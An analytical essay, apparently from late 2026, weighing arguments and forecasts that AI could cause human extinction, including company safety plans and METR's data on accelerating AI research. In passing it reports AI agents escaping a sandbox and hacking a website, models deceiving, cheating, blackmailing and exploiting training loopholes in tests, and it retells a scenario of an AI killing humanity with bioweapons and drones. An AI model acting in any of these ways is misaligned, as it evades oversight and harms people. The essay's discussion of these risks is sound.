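None of the five steps involves hatred or an order to kill. Axios separates two broad fears about AI, that people will use it as a weapon and that people will lose control of it. Only the first requires anyone to intend harm. The standard illustration of the second is an AI that wipes out humanity while making paper clips, which Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026) uses to introduce the recent warnings.

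Turner also makes a more familiar comparison, between AI agents and gig workers. A customer who orders a meal gives the courier a destination and a deadline, but doesn't choose the route. If the courier rides on the pavement and knocks someone over, nobody asked for that, and the courier had nothing against the victim. The courier filled a gap in the instructions in a way the customer hadn't foreseen.

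The comparison also shows why people worry more about AI agents than about couriers. A courier has restraints that the customer never had to specify, such as a conscience, a fear of the police and a wish not to get hurt, while an AI agent has only whatever restraint its training gave it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, mentions a recent case in which OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face's website. She thinks the case gave the public a tangible example of AI doing things that would be crimes if a person did them.

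The comparison with a careless courier explains how harm can happen without malice, which covers much of the second step and part of the third. But a careless courier doesn't take over the delivery company, and the comparison gives no reason to think that the harm would grow until it killed everyone. Turner needs the fourth and fifth steps to argue that.

### How the pessimists differ

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of extinction. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the announcement ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Soares has since put the chance of extinction at 95 per cent or more if AI development stays on its current path, according to dev.ua's *Ex-Google engineer*, which cites The Times of London.

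The same article misleadingly adds that Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the main AI companies agree with Soares. In 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thought the risk was 1 per cent could sign that statement.

Turner's estimate is about a third of Soares's, partly because by 2024 Turner thought much of the field's case for catastrophe was confused. His estimate is still high for someone with that view.

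Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives a higher estimate than Turner, but more tentatively. He writes that there is about a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He says he isn't claiming precision, and that the number reflects how many basic debates about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

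He thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but the deaths could come later, so his essay doesn't directly support Turner's ten-year figure. Using 50 per cent to express deep uncertainty is also questionable, because someone who had no idea whether any of the five steps would happen, and gave each one even odds, would end up at about 3 per cent.

Krueger thinks extinction is "more likely than not" if governments don't change course, and he gives no deadline either. He accepts that AI could go rogue but suspects the source of the problem is more social than technical. Mattila, who conducted the interviews as a sceptic, asked why people couldn't just switch AI off. Krueger compared the problem to climate change. People could stop burning fossil fuels, but every company and country has a reason to continue, and stopping would require all of them to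 act together. Firms that let AI make their decisions would outcompete firms that didn't, until people were nominally rich but no longer in charge of anything. At the extreme, he imagines an economy of successful companies with no humans left alive.

This version largely avoids the fourth step, because no AI has to hide its plans and wait. Its weakness is the inference that people who lose power would die. Mattila pointed out that many poor villages and isolated countries have resisted modern technology and still exist, despite being hopelessly outmatched. Krueger answered that people who don't adopt AI would become easy to exploit, and that many weak states are already puppets in practice. That may be right, but people in puppet states are still alive, so Krueger would need to show that AI systems would treat powerless humans much worse than powerful humans treat them now. He also said there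 was still a good chance things would turn out "okay or even great" on the present course.

Small differences in confidence at each step could account for much of the spread in these estimates. Suppose a person gives all five steps the same probability, each time assuming that the earlier ones have happened. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of all five is 95 per cent, which is Soares's figure. At 87 per cent per step it is 50 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is Turner's one in three:

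$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

There is no sign that any of them worked out their numbers this way. The calculation can also understate the risk, because it leaves out deliberate misuse by people and routes that skip a step, as Krueger's does. But 80 per cent looks too high for the second step, and for the fifth within ten years, so anyone who reaches one in three by this argument alone has to be very sure of the other steps.

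### What insiders' testimony is worth

Many people took the argument seriously in September 2026 because of who was making it. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Forlini counted more than 150 million views of the post within two days.

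Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, although the company was preparing to go public, so money is unlikely to have been his motive. But Forlini complained that he offered no documents and no specific examples of the companies ignoring a warning sign. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, noted that Coxon hadn't revealed any non-public information about either company. He had little time to gather any at Anthropic, since he only moved there in July 2026, after three years at OpenAI, according to TechSpot.

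Coxon did establish that some insiders sincerely believe this, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly confirmed it. They could still be wrong, so it matters whether they have seen something that other people haven't.

Staff at AI companies can use models before release, watch experiments fail, and see how much time managers allow for safety work. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under control is valuable because he is in a position to know and it embarrasses his employer. It is better evidence than his estimate of over 10 per cent.

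However, Gaydio reported that Hubinger also said "the risk from present models is low". He fears systems that AI might build later, which nobody inside Anthropic has seen either. Insiders can observe how fast AI is improving, which bears on the first step, and some of what goes wrong in training, which bears on the second. But they have to rely on the same arguments as anybody else to judge whether a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity and then kill everyone.

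The people who speak up are also not a random sample. Krueger read about rogue AI online before he joined the field, and he joined partly to find out whether the experts had an answer. He found that hardly anyone had thought about it. Turner's concern goes back to his years with Stuart Russell. If people go into AI safety because they already fear AI, it isn't surprising that AI safety researchers fear it, and their fear didn't originate in their work. News coverage adds to the effect because researchers who are content to stay in their jobs don't make headlines.

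Selection can also work the other way, because some of the people most afraid of AI refuse to work for these companies. Employees who hold shares also have a strong motive to believe their work is safe. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Shared culture is a more serious problem. One commentator whom NDTV quoted after Coxon's resignation thought that at least a large minority at Anthropic held views like Coxon's, and that such views were less common at OpenAI and not that common at DeepMind or Meta. He linked them to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. This is one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, what staff have seen doesn't easily explain the differences between companies, since all of them train similar models. Agreement among colleagues who read the same essays and spend time together is weaker evidence than the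 same number of independent opinions.

The people giving these warnings also agree less than the headlines suggest. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026, but Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that it asked the US government to support international efforts to manage the pace of AI development, which a person could want without expecting extinction. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels both left Google DeepMind with warnings, but Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Engels spoke of serious harm within five years, which could mean many things short of everyone dying. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* says Turner left Google over concerns similar to Coxon's, but his own essays are about military contracts.

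Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 statement on extinction and is at least as well placed to observe the company as Turner was. When Fortune (2026) asked her how likely extinction was, she said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess.

The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). According to its summary, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. This is too strong as a general rule, because outsiders have no other way to learn what companies are doing with unreleased models. It is a much fairer criticism of insiders' estimates of the risk of human extinction.

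## The case for a low risk, or none

Many people who follow AI closely put the risk far below Turner's one in three. Some think human extinction isn't realistic. Others, including people who run leading AI companies, think the danger is real but expect to manage it while they keep building AI.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the company whose chips train most of the leading AI models, puts the risk at zero. According to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026), he dismissed warnings of extinction by 2030 as exaggerated and irresponsible. It is easier to defend the claim that AI won't cause extinction by 2030 than by 2036, when Turner's ten years run out. Huang says the fears are not grounded in science, and it is true that nobody has measured the risk, but that also makes an estimate of zero hard to justify.

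Other sceptics give reasons, and some of their reasons are much better than others.

### Intelligence and power

Steven Pinker thinks fear of superintelligence rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, had challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paper clips. He objected that worried people treat intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolate from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

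Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his case didn't depend on anything so philosophical. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later versions will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He added that abilities tend to rise together, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

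He also reviewed Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022, when some language models could not work out that two trophies plus one make three, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes. In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By October 2026, Alexander could point to an internal OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

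Progress in 2026 has weakened other arguments of this kind. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reported that performance levelled off after two to four extra reasoning steps, and that no leading model had ever originated a new architecture. Such an early limit on reasoning is hard to reconcile with a model that solves Navier–Stokes. The claim about architectures may still hold, but it is less reassuring than it was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI already writes much of the company's code and substantially speeds up work on the next generation of models.

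Alexander therefore has the stronger argument about capability. But a system could outperform every human at mathematics and still control nothing. The best sceptical essay on the subject starts from this point. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge have made them far more powerful.

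Narayanan and Kapoor then split the feared disaster into two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that an all-powerful AI would be benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from getting that power.

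They also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. This argument holds for a tool that does what its user wants. It is weaker for a system with aims of its own, because people don't gain the full benefit of an adviser that misleads them. People could use other AI systems to check it, but then they would have to trust those.

Some of the essay's argument does depend on limits to AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, argues that both predictions are already false or soon will be. The essay also said that AI's effect on real-world software engineering seemed modest. That was out of date within a year, when Amodei reported that some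 of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI.

The pessimists' best reply on power is that people will give it to AI. Amodei asks his readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to think about ten times as fast as a person. He believes it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. The thought experiment assumes much of the power it is meant to demonstrate, because a computer program, unlike a country, can act only through the access people give it. But companies make money by giving AI agents access to code, email and payments, so the industry is working to close the gap between intelligence and power.

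### The distance between a model and a death

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, told Warrier (2026), in *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity*, that there is no "clean path" from AI development to human extermination. He said a long set of decisions has to come before anything can happen in the real world. For a biological weapon, for example, someone has to obtain the materials, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that suppliers who screen their orders can stop an attack more effectively than a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. This fits RAND's finding that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone.

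A weaker but common objection is that AI can't take over because it has no body. Amodei replies that it could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the design of new robots. It might not need either, because people already do a lot of work for others they have never met, and an AI system with money could hire someone to collect a parcel. These arguments show that software can act in the physical world, but not that it could kill eight billion people.

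*AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in April 2025, tries to fill in the rest. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes its account of how a superintelligent AI kills humanity. In this account, the AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way and releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which infect almost everyone without causing symptoms. It then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and drones kill the people left in bunkers and submarines.

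Pinker quotes this story to show how absurd he finds it, but it answers two serious objections. The factories come before the killing, so the AI no longer depends on human workers, and the drones deal with the survivors. However, the story depends on a long list of assumptions about robots, biology and secrecy. Each extra detail makes it more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. Rejecting this story doesn't rule out the others, and a superintelligence might find a method that nobody has thought of. That possibility is a good reason to put the risk above zero but a poor reason to put it at one in three.

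Ravindran's argument has a different weakness, which is that the decisions he has in mind are not independent. A company that lets an agent place orders without asking anyone removes a series of human checks with a single decision. His barrier could therefore become much weaker by 2036, depending on how quickly companies and governments automate.

### Whether institutions can adapt in time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from getting people to adopt them, and they think the last two are slow. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only once they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganized the work. Learning in the real world is also slower than learning in a game.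 AlphaZero mastered its games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

In their view, slow adoption also filters out dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the clips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. A system with that flaw would never get to run a factory, let alone the world. They note that safety and commercial success have gone together among self-driving car companies. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025.

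For the systems that do get through, they list controls, most of them ordinary engineering, that do not depend on an AI having good aims. Engineers can give each system only the access it needs for its task, a rule known in computer security as least privilege. They can add circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and design its actions to be reversible. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones.

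Several opponents have answered the essay at length. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that most of the economy will adopt AI slowly. A hospital or a power company can't rebuild itself around AI in a couple of years. This is strong evidence against any route to extinction within a decade that requires machines to replace people throughout the physical economy. It is much weaker evidence about the AI companies, which can start using their own models as soon as they work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the speed of progress in methods isn't directly relevant, because harm comes mainly from deployment. But OpenAI's agents were only running in a sandbox when they escaped and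 hacked Hugging Face.

The paper-clip robot is also too easy a case, because it misbehaves in front of its owners and they fix it. The pessimists worry about a system that behaves well until it has enough access to win. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider such deception, which they call "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and they expect better AI to help detect it. They also point out that developers can examine the inside of a system, while the system can't do the same to them. Whether developers can do this well enough is an open question, and calling the problem "mere" assumes that they will have time to get it right.

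Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities or predicting what comes after it. A reader could accept their picture as the most likely future and still think there was a 10 per cent chance of something far worse, though it would be harder to accept it and also believe in a one-in-three chance of extinction by 2036.

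Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology is about how society adopts it, so the best test is how quickly organizations trust AI with important decisions. The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute that thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. They planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026, for publication in 2027.

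### Who gains from the fear

A different group of critics asks why the public is discussing extinction at all. O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the warnings "politics masked as predictions" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as the only people who can prevent it. Merchant (2026), a technology journalist, uses the phrase "doom marketing" in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful to investors, customers and governments. He tells people who ask him that AI will not go rogue and kill them.

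The critics disagree about what the companies want. O'Sullivan thinks the story helps them keep regulation to a minimum. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which large companies want strict rules because small rivals couldn't comply with them. The same company could want different rules at different times, but a theory that fits both strict regulation and none is hard to test.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives two good reasons to doubt that the fear is a corporate invention. First, people outside the companies share it. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Second, some executives feared AI before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about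 the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he hired a policy adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race.

Some of this evidence is weaker than Alexander suggests. The survey question combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't give a figure for extinction alone. He also presents Geoffrey Hinton as independent of the big companies, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Still, Alexander has shown that much of the fear is sincere and older than the companies.

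Philip Ball's criticism in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* applies even if the warnings are sincere. He suggests that technology executives have told the story of their own special genius for so long that they now believe it. He complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. He thinks the real counter-argument is about this framing, not about whether the risk is 10 per cent or some other figure.

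Ball is right that journalists should have asked where the numbers came from, but a company could exaggerate a danger for profit and the danger could still exist. People who play down the risk have financial interests too. Huang sells chips to companies that train large models and would lose business if they slowed down. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If financial interest were enough to dismiss a warning, it would also be enough to dismiss their reassurance. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) argues more sensibly that the executives may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, and that ignoring the danger could still be catastrophic.

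### Present harms

Many of the same critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to data centres and the use of AI in war. O'Sullivan writes about an algorithm that controls warehouse workers' movements and automated weapons systems that target Palestinian neighbourhoods. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people than of AI doing so on its own.

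These are serious harms, and some of them have already killed people. But present harms don't show that a future one is unlikely. At most they show that governments have their priorities wrong, and only if there is evidence that worrying about extinction makes governments do less about other problems. O'Sullivan's main American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its toughest obligations on developers of the largest models. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared, so it can't explain much about later neglect.

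The events of September 2026 also fit the theory badly. Merchant thinks Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted so much attention partly because people were already angry about data centres and the way AI companies behave. He suggests that the idea of extinction, which he rejects, may strengthen the movement against those companies. Turner is another counterexample, because he believes AI could kill everyone and he spent his last months at Google fighting its military and surveillance contracts.

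Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) makes the more specific claim that overstating what AI can do is itself dangerous, because it encourages armies and hospitals to use systems that aren't ready, and people who don't know the technology are then more likely to accept wrong answers. That is plausible, and it is a good reason for anyone who warns about superintelligence to be clear about what current models get wrong. But it counts against Turner only if he is exaggerating. A hospital manager who believed his claim that developers don't fully understand their own systems should be more careful about buying one.

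### Managing the danger while building

Pinker and Alexander disagree less in practice than their tone suggests. Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers and distinguishes work on AI safety from predictions of doom. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at one in five to one in three, so the top of his range matches Turner's figure. Yet Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict on their exchange, observes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

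Amodei's essay is the fullest statement of this middle position from someone who runs an AI company. He rejects the idea that developers can rule out AI going wrong by training it to obey. Models have already deceived people, cheated and attempted blackmail in tests.

He also rejects the claim that AI systems will inevitably seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He thinks people who make this claim mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. According to Anthropic's research, models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among those characters. Turner made a similar complaint in 2024.

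Amodei still holds a more modest version of the worry. Models sometimes behave strangely for reasons nobody predicted. More capable models are also better at pursuing an aim over a long time, and a few of their strange aims could be destructive. A model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat the other players. He doesn't claim that any of these is likely. His version is harder to refute than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't depend on one particular scenario, but for the same reason it doesn't show how high the probability should be.

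The first of the four defences he proposes is better training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a long document of values and principles that it calls a constitution. The document mostly explains principles and the reasons for them, because nobody can list every situation in advance. Anthropic hopes that a model with a stable character will behave well in situations its training never covered.

The second defence is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers have found tens of millions of internal patterns in Claude that correspond to recognizable ideas, and they can strengthen a pattern to see how the model's behaviour changes. Amodei compares interpretability to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding a part that is about to break. In principle, it could reveal deception that every test had missed.

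Third, companies should monitor their models in real use and publish the problems they find, so that others can look for them too. Fourth, governments should pass laws, because some companies will not take precautions voluntarily. Amodei wanted to begin with rules that force developers to disclose their risks and safety practices, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and to add stricter ones if the evidence became stronger. He worried that heavy rules based on weak evidence would waste effort and provoke a backlash.

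With all this in place, he wrote, "our odds are good". He gave no figure.

Google DeepMind has published a similar plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Turner, sets out two lines of defence against misaligned AI. Developers first try to train a model to have the right aims, using other AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't check alone. They then assume that this may have failed, so they limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as a company would with an employee it didn't fully trust. This second line is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although DeepMind takes superhuman AI much more seriously than they do.

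Both companies expect to correct mistakes as they go. An example from Anthropic shows how that can work. Researchers told a version of Claude not to cheat on its training tasks, but the tasks had loopholes, and it learned to exploit them. It then started misbehaving in unrelated ways, as if it had taken on the character of someone who breaks rules. When the researchers instead told the model to use any loophole it found, because that would help them understand the tasks, the wider misbehaviour went away. They found the fault in a system that was too weak to do much damage, and they could use what they learned when they trained the next one.

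If most dangerous faults appear like this, in weak systems and with time to fix them, the risk could be far below one in three. DeepMind's paper explicitly assumes that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, so each model should be similar enough to the last for developers to apply what they learned from it. But the paper doesn't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, developers might have to learn the same lessons in weeks instead of years.

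Amodei himself identifies another weakness. He thinks hidden faults are especially likely to appear when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then do many things it couldn't do before, including concealing its actions. Experience with weaker models would help least at that point. He also doubts that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, since companies train them in similar ways and they could all fail together. Any plan that relies on one AI to supervise another has the same problem.

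Amodei's position has since changed. In September 2026, Franzen reports, he called on companies and countries to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI, and warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had written earlier that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent danger, so he seems to have decided that disclosure rules and better training were no longer enough alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026).

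These defences work only if companies will delay a product when they find a fault they can't fix. Amodei says he worries most about the least responsible developers, and he expects commercial competition to make caution harder. Turner, who helped write DeepMind's plan, left doubting that the company would hold firm under pressure. His evidence was a military contract rather than a dangerous model, but a company that gives way over a contract may well do the same over a model.

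## Could superintelligence arrive within 12 to 18 months?

Twelve to eighteen months from Turner's talk on 23 October 2026 is late October 2027 to late April 2028. Other people who follow AI closely have given their own dates, but they mean different things by superintelligence, and some are forecasting AGI, a less demanding threshold.

In June 2026, Scott Alexander gave separate odds for three levels of AI in *My AI Opinions*, published in Astral Codex Ten. He defines the first, AGI, as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The second is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields, though different systems might lead in different fields. At the third level, which he names after Nick Bostrom, an AI with its own laboratories and factories could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year. The second level is closest to the usual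 meaning of superintelligence.

Alexander puts the chance of AGI at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He also gives a 25 per cent chance that AI gets from AGI to the genius level in under a year, and a 50 per cent chance that it takes under four years. AI would reach the genius level by April 2028 only if AGI came early and the next step was quick. Multiplying the two 25 per cent figures gives about 6 per cent. The chance implied by his forecasts is probably higher, because AI that speeds up AI research would bring both dates forward. But it can't be much more than 25 per cent, since AGI has to come first. In the scenario he thinks most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI reaches his highest level in the late 2030s.

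In February 2026, eight months before Turner's warning, Sam Altman gave a similar date. He said at India's AI summit that early forms of superintelligence could emerge within a couple of years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. That would be around February 2028, though "early" could include systems that fall short of full superintelligence. He also said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, but that could happen with billions of copies of a competent assistant, none of them superintelligent.

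Around the time of the same summit, Demis Hassabis forecast that AGI was five to eight years away, which would mean 2031 at the earliest. If he is right, even AGI will be almost three years away when Turner's 18 months end.

Two more recent extrapolations give dates in or near this window. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests leading AI models, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current speed-up in AI research compounds. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI's share of its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes him as saying that the trend would have Claude leading research inside the company by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

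Even if AI research were fully automated, reaching superintelligence by April 2028 would probably require an intelligence explosion.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

Researchers at an AI company think of an improvement, write the code for it, try it on a small model and put whatever works into the next large training run. AI already does much of the coding. As it gets better at this, researchers can test more ideas each month, and the company gets a better model sooner. That model can take over more of the research, so the one after it comes sooner still. METR noted in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that in some economic models this process compresses many years of progress into months.

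Two things slow the loop. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. They also have to test their ideas on scarce, expensive chips, which don't run any faster when the researchers think faster.

Suppose that a company's first improvement takes 12 months. Each improvement then makes research $s$ times faster, but the next one needs $h$ times as much research. The time per improvement changes like this:

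$$T_{n+1} = T_n \times \frac{h}{s}$$

If $s$ is larger than $h$, each improvement comes faster than the last. If $s$ is smaller, the loop fades. Here are three invented cases, with the number of months that each improvement takes:

| Case | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop grows ($s=2$, $h=1.5$) | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 36.6 |
| Ideas get harder too fast ($s=1.5$, $h=2$) | 12 | 16 | 21.3 | 28.4 | 37.9 | 115.7 |
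| Experiments set a limit | 12 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 48.3 |

The last case uses the same $s$ and $h$ as the first, but every improvement requires six months of experiments that AI can't shorten. Only the other six months shrink, so however good its models become, this company can never make improvements more than twice as fast as when it started.

The real limit is probably softer than that, because researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully or run them on smaller models. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. With the same chips, nine times as much labour then gives three times as much progress (the square root of nine). Under this formula extra labour always helps a bit, whereas under a hard limit it eventually stops helping. Two people who agree about everything AI can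 do today could still disagree about 2028 because they disagree about how hard the limit is.

Alexander calls the loop one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He can imagine either that it stalls for lack of computing power or that progress goes "vertical".

### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best public evidence about the loop comes from METR's outside investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't try those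 itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

Part of this rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the benchmark scores alone don't establish a doubling.

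METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI now causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described early "signs of life". So far, the loop mostly consists of AI helping human researchers.

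Cotra argues that the help must be enormous. Suppose half of a company's progress normally comes from more computing power and half from better methods, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Methods then have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Under the square-root formula, that takes nine times as much research labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

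This estimate is very sensitive to METR's headline number. With the same assumptions, an overall acceleration of 1.4 would require labour to be only about 3.2 times as productive.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's estimate. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it is weak support for the estimate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Even if employees are right that they write code much faster, they may still have to wait days for a training run to finish.

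A rival explanation, which needs no loop, is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit as OpenAI from training reasoning models, a year or more later. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best score on it began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings by pointing out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled.

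If so, Anthropic moved from one steady pace to another, and there is no reason to expect a further doubling. The lower figure for all developers fits this reading, because the earlier trend for the whole industry already includes OpenAI's acceleration. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but its claim is about what keeps the pace high now.

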